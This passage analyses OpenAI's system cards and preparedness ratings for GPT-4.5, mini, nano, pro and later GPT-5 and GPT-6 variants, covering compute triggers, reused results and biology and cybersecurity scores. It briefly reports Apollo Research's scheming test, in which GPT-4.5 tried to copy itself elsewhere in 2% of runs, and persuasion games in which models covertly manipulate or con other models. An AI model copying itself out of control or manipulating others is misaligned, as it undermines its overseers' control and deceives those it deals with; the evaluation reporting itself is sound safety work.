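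OpenAI also asked GPT-4.5 long questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Before safety training, the model scored 59% on the stage called magnification, 0% on formulation and between 19% and 28% on the other three. The released version scored 0% on all five because it refused to answer. The earlier scores better indicate what the model could do if someone got around its refusals.

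OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 trailed its other models on most preparedness tests holds up best against deep research, its web-searching agent:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 18% | 28% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 72% | 72% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 85% | 90% |
| Resolving real software issues | 38% | about 68% |
| Tasks related to acquiring resources | 40% | about 78% |
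| Freelance programming tasks | 20% | about 46% |
| Winning at least a bronze medal in machine-learning contests | 11% | 11% |
| Tricking another model into saying a codeword | 72% | 24% |

GPT-4.5's results were closer to o1's. It scored slightly higher than o1 on the freelance programming tasks, the same in the machine-learning contests and similarly on virology. It scored lower on laboratory protocols and marginally lower on hazardous biology knowledge.

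Persuasion was the clear exception. In the codeword game, one model tries to get another to say a particular word without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, more than any other model OpenAI tested. In a second game, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from a model that has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got money in 57% of conversations, again the highest rate, often by asking for only two or three dollars, but deep research collected more in total.

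When OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier capabilities, the model had the highest score of any OpenAI model in persuasion, one of the four categories the company's policy tracked. OpenAI could reply that winning these games is not a new capability, since the targets were AI models and earlier models could already win sometimes. It also wrote in the system card that persuasive writing is only part of the real-world risk and that it was reconsidering its tests. Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from version 2 of the framework, under which GPT-4.5's best preparedness results would not count.

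Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4.5. METR, which evaluates how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. It estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. That put the model between GPT-4o and o1, though METR ran its quick experiments with software optimised for o1.

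METR thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks. In its post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR said it based this belief mainly on its general understanding of current models. It did not consider its tests or the results OpenAI had shared sufficient by themselves.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4.5 would scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal against its developers' wishes. Apollo rated the risk lower than o1's, though GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o. In one test, Apollo told GPT-4.5 to pursue its goal at all costs, and the model tried to copy itself elsewhere in 2% of runs.

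OpenAI saved effort on human red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. It reused difficult prompts from its work on o3-mini and deep research rather than commissioning new red teaming. OpenAI explained that these prompts remained informative because models still failed many of them. It did not cite the frontier label as a reason.

### Four meanings of "frontier"

Much of the disagreement about GPT-4.5 comes from using one word for four different properties.

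| Meaning | Question | Answer for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training scale | Did it take more training compute than earlier models? | Almost certainly yes |
| Rank among OpenAI's models | Was it OpenAI's most capable model? | No overall, but it led in factual knowledge and, according to OpenAI, in chat |
| Rank in the market | Did it match or beat the best competing models? | Not in mathematics or programming |
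| New dangerous capability | Could it cause or assist severe harm in ways earlier models could not? | Probably not, with some doubt about persuasion |

The strongest reason to call GPT-4.5 a frontier model is its size. Interconnects described it as the biggest model the general public had ever been able to test, and concluded that it was a frontier model with an unexciting release. OpenAI also used "frontier" in this sense when it titled a section of the original card "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning", the kind of training it had scaled up. It also included GPT-4.5 in a test of how well "each frontier model" could manipulate GPT-4o, although it may have copied that phrase from an earlier card.

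GPT-4.5's rank among OpenAI's models depends on the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented it as the company's largest and best model for chat. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Mowshowitz reports 62.5% for GPT-4.5, 47% for o1, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. On logic, however, GPT-4.5 loses to o3-mini. These results fit Sam Altman's description of GPT-4.5 as a different kind of intelligence that would not "crush benchmarks".

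The same problem arises when GPT-4.5 is compared with other companies' models. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet* (2025) found that GPT-4.5 did worse on programming tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released earlier that week. GPT-4.5 also fell short of the top models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Kahn adds that many early users found GPT-4.5 worse at mathematics, coding and logic than R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

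New dangerous capability is the closest of the four to the framework's purpose, and OpenAI's stated reasons rely on it most. But OpenAI cannot use it to decide which models to test. OpenAI knew that GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and deep research on most preparedness evaluations because it had already run them. It would be circular for a company to decide that a model was not frontier because of such results, and then to exempt the model from testing because it was not frontier.

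A test based on training scale avoids that circularity. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to confirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and to automatically count any future model that used more compute than its predecessors as one. That rule would be easy to apply but insufficient by itself, because it could miss a system like deep research, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 on most of the dangerous tasks in the card.

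A very large model may also matter because of what developers can build from it. Interconnects argues that reinforcement learning, which developers use to make reasoning models, works better on bigger models. It also suggests that OpenAI had probably been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.5 might become the base of a reasoning model with new abilities. On this view, its modest scores in February 2025 understated its importance.

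OpenAI could answer that it should test the later reasoning model once that model exists. This avoids treating every large model as dangerous, and it works if OpenAI does test the later model. It is less reassuring if OpenAI then calls that model a mere derivative. A model's size is therefore a better reason to examine it than to conclude that it is dangerous.

### Did GPT-4.5 set off the compute trigger?

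The 2023 framework required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. If the deleted claim about "computational efficiency" meant that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's effective compute, the increase amounted to about 3.3 doublings:

log₂(10) ≈ 3.32

OpenAI would have passed the twofold trigger three times on the way from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant that, because efficiency normally covers only the gain from better methods, not the amount of computation. Interconnects estimates that GPT-4.5 had about five times GPT-4's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about twice as much training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it would have risen about tenfold. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also suggests a possible tenfold increase, based on a remark by OpenAI about each new order of magnitude.

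If training compute rose tenfold and each unit was ten times as effective, effective compute would have risen a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. That seems a less likely reading of OpenAI's sentence, which may have used "efficiency" loosely. OpenAI almost certainly did not mean that GPT-4.5 was ten times cheaper to run. According to Interconnects, GPT-4.5 launched at $75 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), compared with $30 for the standard version of the original GPT-4.

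It also matters which earlier model GPT-4.5 is compared with. GPT-4 was almost two years old when GPT-4.5 came out, and OpenAI had tested other models in between. OpenAI says it built GPT-4.5 on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o already had three times GPT-4's effective compute, a tenfold rise over GPT-4 would be a rise of about 3.3 times over GPT-4o, or 1.7 doublings. GPT-4.5 would stay below the trigger only if GPT-4o had at least five times GPT-4's effective compute. OpenAI has published no figure that would show whether it did.

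The deleted figure may also have been wrong. But the trigger needed only a doubling, so if the baseline is GPT-4, a figure of ten could be several times too high without changing the result. On the available estimates, GPT-4.5 probably set off the trigger. OpenAI tested the model during training, which is consistent with its duty to do so, although the card does not give the number of test rounds or how much compute separated them.

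GPT-4.5 also illustrates the main weakness of a compute trigger. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI speaker who said that a shortage of compute had limited models up to GPT-4, whereas a shortage of data began to limit some aspects of GPT-4.5. Lockwood takes this as an admission that adding processors no longer improves quality proportionally. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore produce much less than a tenfold increase in dangerous capabilities. That is a reason not to use compute to rate a model's risk, but a trigger only determines which models get tested. For GPT-4.5, it would have prompted tests that found medium risk in two categories.

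### The same label for GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model and so would not have a separate card. In February, OpenAI had also described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model, but had done so in a full system card.

GPT-4.1 was a substantial release. In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o, paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 80% of the time. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4.5 with the GPT-4.1 family in its service for developers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-4.1 remained in ChatGPT until February 2026.

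OpenAI had tested GPT-4.5, obtained a rating from the SAG and written a full card while the text still described the model as not frontier. Whoever wrote that description evidently did not think it made the card unnecessary. This counts against reconciling the two decisions by treating the edit to the GPT-4.5 card as a change of classification. On that interpretation, GPT-4.5 would be a frontier model, and OpenAI would have consistently published cards only for frontier models.

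OpenAI may also have changed its practice between February and April, or published the GPT-4.5 card for other reasons, such as the model's size and prominence. The two cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They do show that in early 2025 the label "not a frontier model" did not determine whether OpenAI published a separate card. OpenAI explained only why GPT-4.1 had no separate card, which does not mean the model went untested.

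Some safety results for GPT-4.1 appeared later, when the model came to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests whether a model resists known methods of getting around its refusals, and 0.96 on similar attacks written by people. GPT-4.5 had scored 0.34 and 0.99 on tests with the same names. These tests measure whether a model resists attempts to misuse it, not whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system.

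## Smaller and higher-compute variants: mini, nano and pro models

OpenAI sells most of its models in several versions. Mini and nano models are cheaper than the main model and usually less capable. Pro models cost far more and usually score higher. Both kinds are hard to classify as frontier or not, because a mini model can beat the main model from a few months earlier, and a pro model can beat the current main model without any new training.

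### How OpenAI makes the variants

A mini model has fewer parameters than a full-size model, so each answer takes less computation. A nano model is smaller still. Developers often make such models by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. OpenAI rarely explains how it made a particular model, so outsiders can seldom tell whether it falls under the framework's presumption about derivatives of models below High (footnote 6).

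OpenAI compares each model with fixed thresholds, not with the rest of its family. As model families improve, the smallest model eventually passes thresholds that only a flagship used to pass. This can happen quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with the two-month-old GPT-5.5 at half the price.

A pro model generally has the same parameters as the main model but spends more computation on each answer. GPT-5 pro uses what OpenAI calls "parallel test time compute", which means the system works on several attempts at once. OpenAI has not published how it combines the attempts. A reader commenting on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) plausibly suggests that software collects several lines of reasoning and selects the best.

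A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

A pro system would do worse than 94%, because it also has to recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy if the system can run a program and see whether it works, and harder if the question is why a laboratory experiment failed.

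Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 66.7% of the time with one attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks with five. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved 99.6% with five.

Pro mode's gain on ordinary work can be modest. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared six settings of GPT-5.5. The strongest pro setting scored 63.09%, about four points more than the lightest non-pro setting, and took 6.8 times as long to answer. Moving to the pro tier helped more than choosing a deeper non-pro setting, but the margins of error for the strongest pro setting and the deepest non-pro setting overlapped.

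### What the rule on strongest settings implies

OpenAI's policy is to test a model at its strongest settings, and OpenAI calls pro a setting. If that is right, tests of the main model should already include pro or something equally strong. If pro is a separate model, OpenAI has to ask whether it needs its own tests. Either way, OpenAI should have evidence about pro-level performance whenever the main model is close to a threshold.

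That evidence doesn't have to come from the pro product. OpenAI usually gives a model 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, which is more generous than pro mode because the model doesn't have to identify which attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts work badly for multiple-choice biology questions, where a model with enough tries would guess the answer, so a pro run is most informative in biology.

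Under the rule, OpenAI must test small models at the highest reasoning effort (the amount of thinking a model does before it answers), even if it sells them at a low setting. This requirement later decided the rating of GPT-5.5 Instant.

### From GPT-4o mini to o3-pro

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 without its own system card. The company relied on the safety measures and testing behind GPT-4o, whose card was still unpublished. In September, it released o1-mini together with o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published one card for both, with separate preparedness scores for o1-mini.

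In December 2024 OpenAI added o1 pro mode for subscribers paying $200 a month. It described the mode as a version of o1 that used more computation to think harder, and gave it no separate system card or preparedness rating.

OpenAI published a full card for its next small model, o3-mini, in January 2025. It had not yet released o3, so there was no larger model's card for o3-mini to share. The company rated o3-mini Medium overall under the 2023 framework. It was OpenAI's first model to reach Medium in autonomy, a category the company tracked for severe harm. It reached that rating because of its skill at programming and research engineering.

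OpenAI treated its two small-model releases of April 2025 differently. It tested o4-mini alongside o3, published the results in a joint system card, and found that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. It released GPT-4.1 mini and nano alongside GPT-4.1 and published no system card for any of the three.

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card, explaining in one sentence that it used the same underlying model as o3 and that the safety details were in the o3 card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Mahajan and a co-author quote, objected that the point of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He accepted that OpenAI might have had good reasons to skip a full assessment, such as similar scores or more important upcoming launches, but thought it should say so. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's results shown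 on the same charts as other models' results.

By mid-2025, OpenAI had published separate preparedness scores for its small reasoning models but not for o1 pro or o3-pro. This is partly justified, because a mini model is a different network, so the flagship's scores may not carry over, while a pro model shares the main model's parameters. But it also meant that OpenAI published less about the variants that were more likely to exceed the main model's capabilities.

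### GPT-5: mini, nano and pro under one card

GPT-5, released in August 2025, included mini versions of its fast model and its reasoning model, which took over in ChatGPT when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI also sold a nano version of the reasoning model to developers and offered a pro version of it in ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on GPT-5 pro, except in biology. It was treating the main reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution, and thought the model was on the cusp of the High threshold. It tested pro as well because parallel computation can raise some scores. OpenAI applied the High designation with or without the pro setting, so the pro results could not have lowered the safeguards. It plotted these results in charts but did not discuss them in the text.

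GPT-5's mini reasoning model surprisingly did better than the main reasoning model on part of OpenAI's cyber range test, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network by chaining several steps together. In one of the easier scenarios, the mini model gained higher access privileges on a small network in 2 of 30 unaided attempts, while the main model never did so unaided. With hints, the mini model was also the first OpenAI model to complete a harder scenario, an attack on an online shop.

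OpenAI suggested that the main model did worse because its attempts were typically shorter. It judged the mini model's results still well short of High, since the unaided success was on an easy scenario and the other successes needed substantial help. That judgment seems right, but a company that tested only the larger model, assuming the smaller one could do no better, would have underestimated GPT-5's hacking ability.

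The card contains much less about the nano model. OpenAI reports, for example, that nano scored 11% for accuracy on a test of short factual questions, compared with 55% for the main reasoning model, but its written discussion of the preparedness results does not discuss nano separately. A very weak model gives little reason for concern, though a score on factual questions is only indirect evidence of hacking or laboratory skills.

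### Pro models without a card

OpenAI didn't extend the GPT-5 exception to the next pro models. Mahajan and a co-author found no public safety evaluations for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, or GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026. On the day it released GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), in which it rated the Thinking model High in biology and cybersecurity.

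The researchers noticed the gap by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The pro model did much better than they expected. On questions about figures in scientific papers, it scored roughly 78% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools. They looked for an official result to compare this with but could not find one.

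They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They inferred this from general benchmarks, not from tests of dangerous skills. They also considered it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content would still apply. They complained that the public had no way to know how capable the best available system was. After readers pointed out the earlier cases, they corrected the post to say that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that pro models were probably software built around the Thinking models.

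### How far the pro setting moved GPT-5.5's scores

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to testing a pro version separately. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.5's results as generally good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tested the pro version where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI published these results:

| Test | Level of concern | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
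|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, with no credit for refusals | 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% |
| General biochemistry | Rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Identifying which candidate protein binds to a target | 50% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA better than a free software tool does | 80% | 13.82% | 16.5% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | None given | Too high for the test to be useful | Not run |
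| Cyber range | None given | 93.33% | No result given |

The biochemistry result shows that the pro setting can raise a score more than a new model does. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 30.97%. Turning on the pro setting added another 6.94 points, about five times as much.

OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate any jump of 30%. It compared GPT-5.5's gain of 1.35 points with that figure, so it evidently meant percentage points, and GPT-5.5 Pro's total gain of 8.29 points was far below the limit. Had OpenAI meant a relative increase, the pro version would have come close:

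8.29 ÷ 30.97 ≈ 27%

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking because it had published no score for GPT-5.4 Pro. The 8.29-point difference therefore reflects both a better model and a higher-compute setting.

On the tacit knowledge test, the pro setting moved the result across the indicative threshold of 80%. The score was 81.67%, or 49 of 60 questions correct, one more than the 48 needed for 80%. With so few questions, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the crossing could easily be luck. It didn't affect the rating, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But for a model family approaching High for the first time, a result like this could determine whether the model needed further investigation.

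By contrast, GPT-5.5 did so poorly on the protein and DNA tests that additional computation barely helped. A pro setting can raise a score only if the underlying model sometimes gets the answer right.

The hacking results are incomplete. OpenAI skipped capture-the-flag for GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already "saturated" it, scoring too high for the test to measure any improvement. That is a sound reason not to run the old test, and by July OpenAI was using a harder set. To test the more important question of whether GPT-5.5 was Critical, OpenAI used very large amounts of computation, letting the model pursue many lines of research in parallel, for days at a time, against widely used software. The model produced no complete attack. This is probably better evidence of the worst that GPT-5.5 Pro could do than a score on the usual tests would have been. But the UK institute found that GPT-5.5's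 performance was still rising at the highest computation limits it tried.

### Why GPT-5.5 Instant was rated High

Instant models answer quickly, with little reasoning. OpenAI had not treated any of them as High until it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, with a card of its own. (There was no GPT-5.4 Instant, so the previous one was GPT-5.3 Instant.)

OpenAI normally runs GPT-5.5 Instant at low reasoning effort, but it tested the model's hacking ability at "xhigh", a much higher effort than users would get (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). The results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had already rated High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant the same rating. On the cyber range, GPT-5.5 Instant completed 10 of 13 scenarios, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for the main GPT-5.5 model.

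OpenAI applied the rule on strongest settings as it should, by rating what the model could do rather than how it would perform as sold. The comparison with GPT-5.4 Thinking also gave staff a concrete standard for rating new models. A model that performs like an earlier High model is also High, whatever its size or price.

The case for treating the model as High looks weaker in biology. GPT-5.5 Instant fell below the expert baseline on both tests of repairing laboratory protocols. It passed 80% on tacit knowledge only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. It did beat the median expert on virology. OpenAI treated the launch as High without explaining how it had weighed these results.

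OpenAI did not test GPT-5.5 Instant for AI self-improvement, reasoning that it was less capable than the main GPT-5.5 model on several general tests. This is reasonable, since the main model was itself below High. But elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI wrote that "evaluations of final checkpoints" showed no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement. OpenAI may have carried this sentence over from the main GPT-5.5 card, which has an almost identical one. If the sentence instead refers to the general tests, it is misleading.

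The Instant card also gives good reason to check each variant's safeguards separately. On a hard set of artificial prompts about biology, the main GPT-5.5 model avoided a dangerous answer 81.3% of the time without automated monitors, while GPT-5.5 Instant did so only 48.1% of the time. With OpenAI's monitors switched on, the Instant figure rose to 92.3%. The main model's results could not have shown that Instant, the less capable model, was much easier to misuse without the monitors.

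### GPT-5.6: three sizes, one rating

In July 2026 OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls this the first time that "smaller and faster members of a model family" had reached High in any category. GPT-5.5 Instant had been rated High since May, so OpenAI evidently does not count Instant models as smaller members of a family.

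Luna is the smallest and cheapest of the three. OpenAI plotted its scores as curves that rise or fall with reasoning effort, and in the text it usually gave an exact figure only for the best model on each test. The text therefore establishes the following about Luna:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Luna | Best GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | Above the threshold | Sol, 55.5% |
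| Repairing published protocols | 54% | Below the threshold | Sol, 43.5% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, counting refusals as correct | 80% | No higher than 84.1% | Terra, 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | No higher than 48.0% | Sol, 48.0% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | No figure in the text | Above the High threshold, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Sol, 96.7% |

OpenAI concluded that results on three of the four biology tests were above their thresholds and that all three models should be rated High as a precaution. Taken literally, this means that Luna passed the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols. But OpenAI discussed the models together and named only the top scorer in its comments on those two tests, so readers have to estimate Luna's margin from the charts.

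The cybersecurity rating has clearer support. Luna beat GPT-5.4 on a new set of 63 difficult capture-the-flag challenges and performed much like it at turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High four months earlier, so it could hardly have rated Luna lower without changing the standard.

To rule out Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI ran its most demanding test on Sol only. Sol failed to build a complete attack on well-defended software. OpenAI reasoned that this result also applied to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and had lower capture-the-flag scores. This is a better argument than size alone, because OpenAI had measured all three models on a related task. The inference is not certain, as GPT-5's mini model had shown a year earlier, but the gap between failing and passing the Critical test was large. The outside organisations that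 tested GPT-5.6 for dangerous capabilities, including SecureBio and the UK institute, also concentrated on Sol.

Models with the same rating could have different safeguards. OpenAI gave Sol and Terra new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. It did not list Luna among the models with this protection, and said it had matched each model's safeguards to its capabilities. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it kept both at High.

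All three GPT-5.6 models also launched with two optional modes that use more computation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The "max" mode reasons for longer, and the "ultra" mode runs several agents in parallel. Plotting scores against reasoning effort works well for reporting the effect of longer reasoning, but less well for showing what several agents can do together.

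### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI documented the GPT-6 family in stages, later adding GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. By then it had changed some of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so it also included Astra's results on the new versions. Readers needed those results to compare the smaller models with Astra on those tests. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI again published a single card for the whole family at launch.

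For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the largest model's failure to reach Critical in cybersecurity tests as evidence that the smaller models would also fall short. It can't do the same for Astra, which is rated Critical in cybersecurity, so it needs to test each smaller model or treat them all as Critical.

### Should variants share a card?

The best argument for letting a pro model share the main model's card is that its release may give attackers little they did not already have. Anyone with access to the main model can ask it the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer. If OpenAI's tests and safeguards for the main model account for such attackers, they should cover pro mode as well. A reader who replied to Mahajan and a co-author attributed this view to OpenAI, but noted that outside users cannot see the model's full reasoning, so their imitation may be worse than the real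 product.

The high price of pro models gives limited protection against misuse. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, 12 times the price of GPT-5.4. That would discourage someone running thousands of petty scams, but it would matter much less to a group planning an attack that could kill thousands of people.

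The argument for covering small models in a shared card is that they are usually weaker and that one card makes comparison easier, since readers can see Sol, Terra and Luna on the same chart. The risk is that OpenAI will assume the smaller models are weaker instead of testing them. GPT-5's mini model beat the main one on the cyber range, and Terra narrowly beat Sol on tacit knowledge, though OpenAI thinks that test may no longer distinguish well between strong models.

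Model variants can share a system card without harm if the card includes each variant's scores on the tests where it might cross a threshold, and a check of that variant's safeguards. The GPT-5.5 card partly meets this standard for GPT-5.5 Pro. Simply referring readers to another model's card, as OpenAI did for o3-pro, doesn't meet it.

GPT-5.4 Pro has no card, and it is hard to judge whether it needed new tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking was already High in biology and cybersecurity, so a higher pro score in either area would have mattered only if it approached Critical. Under the framework's general test, OpenAI could have decided that this was implausible and that no new tests were necessary. But a pro setting is also the most likely way for an existing model to get closer to Critical without further training, and OpenAI published neither a score nor an argument to show that GPT-5.4 Pro was still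 far from that level.

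## Updated and fine-tuned models: addenda and reused results

Unlike using a pro setting, updating or fine-tuning a model changes its parameters, so scores from before the change come from a slightly different model. OpenAI can rerun all its preparedness tests, rerun some of them, or rely on the earlier results.

OpenAI faces this choice often. It first reported on GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and its list of safety documents includes two more reports on revised versions by 29 October.

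### What each choice requires

A complete new round of tests requires the fewest assumptions. OpenAI should run it on the version it plans to release, at the strongest settings, with tests that are still hard enough to measure an improvement.

Repeating only some of the tests is sound if the skipped ones could not change OpenAI's decision, or if the new training is unlikely to affect the skills they measure. A version with extra training in programming needs new tests of hacking and AI research, because both draw on programming, while a version trained only to write shorter answers probably needs fewer new tests.

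Relying entirely on an earlier result takes the least work but is the hardest choice to justify. OpenAI needs a real test result for the earlier model, evidence that the new version has similar abilities, and a wide gap between the old score and the threshold. If the threshold were 30% and the earlier model scored 5%, the new version could triple that score and still reach only half the threshold, but if the earlier model scored 29%, a gain of one percentage point would reach it.

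OpenAI should rerun its refusal tests whether or not it reruns its capability tests, because further training is more likely to change refusals than any other safeguard.

The risk of reusing a result also depends on the result. If OpenAI wrongly reuses a High rating, it keeps some safeguards the model doesn't need, but if it wrongly reuses a lower rating, it releases a dangerous model without necessary safeguards. OpenAI therefore needs less evidence to reuse a High rating.

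In March 2026 OpenAI carried forward two High ratings to GPT-5.4 Thinking, one for biology from GPT-5.2 Thinking and one for cybersecurity from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It rated the model below High for self-improvement, citing evaluations of final checkpoints. This division of effort is sensible, although a model with a carried-forward High rating might still reach the Critical level.

### From addenda to separate cards

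In 2025 OpenAI often documented a new version by supplementing an existing system card. In March it published an addendum to the GPT-4o card covering image generation, and in May it published one to the o3 and o4-mini card covering Codex, its coding agent. It supplemented the GPT-5 card twice, to cover GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.1 in November.

The two Codex releases used models with further training in programming, which is a reason to retest their hacking and AI research skills. Footnote 6 made retesting less pressing for the first release, because its parent model, o3, was below High in every category. The footnote did not cover GPT-5-Codex, because its parent, GPT-5, was already High in biology. GPT-5-Codex was in much the same position as the hypothetical Larch Mini, which also had extra training in programming and a parent that was High in biology but below High in cybersecurity.

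The jump in capture-the-flag scores between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led OpenAI to plan more cautiously. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was now "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. This reverses the presumption in footnote 6, at least for models that OpenAI regards as new. It is less clear whether OpenAI counts an update to an existing model as new.

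OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as an update to the GPT-5 card, a month after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It described the safety approach as largely unchanged, but the same safeguards can accompany a much more capable model. OpenAI also labels these documents inconsistently. On the page announcing the GPT-5.2 "update", it invites readers to "Read the System Card", and it calls the GPT-5.1 document a system card in one place and an addendum in another.

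In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex received its own card and became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In that case, the change of form accompanied a change in capability. Later releases fit the pattern less neatly:

| Release | Form of the report | Preparedness rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card | High in biology |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Its own card | First model High in cybersecurity |
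| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Its own card | High in biology and cybersecurity, like its predecessors |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Its own card | First Instant model High in either category |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Update | High in both categories, as in July |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Its own card | Critical in cybersecurity, like its parent |

An addendum can also report extensive testing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for life-science research. It has a separate section for each of eight biology tests, and others on cybersecurity, self-improvement and safeguards.

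An addendum's title doesn't establish a model's rating. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model than Astra, but readers can't tell from the title whether Terra shares Astra's Critical rating. To classify a release, they need to find out which version OpenAI tested in each category.

### The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The July versions remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two different models named GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once. OpenAI distinguished them by month in a 28-page update and kept the July ratings for both models, which were High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement.

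OpenAI ran many preparedness tests again, skipped others and gave a reason for most of the omissions. It tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, as its rule on strongest settings requires. These are the results for Sol that readers can compare with July:

| Test | Level it informs | Threshold | Sol in July | Sol in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing published protocols | High, biology | 54% | 43.5% | 44.14% |
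| Identifying which candidate protein binds to a target | Critical, biology | 30% | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA better than a free software tool does | Critical, biology | 90% | 13.7% | 12.55% |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package | Critical, biology | 0.600 | 0.529 | Not run |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | High, cybersecurity | No figure in the text | 96.7% | 97.06% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software | Critical, cybersecurity | No figure in the text | Below Critical | No result given |
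| Self-improvement tests | High, self-improvement | No figure in the text | Below High | Not run |

#### Biology

OpenAI reran all four tests for the High level in biology. Both models passed the thresholds for virology, tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, but not the one for published protocols. They passed the tacit knowledge threshold only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Because each model passed three of the four thresholds, OpenAI had good grounds for keeping the rating.

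For the Critical level, OpenAI ran two of its three tests. Both results were below their thresholds, so OpenAI skipped the third under a "majority rule". In that test, a model predicts how well variants of the outer shell of AAV, a virus researchers use to deliver gene therapy, will package.

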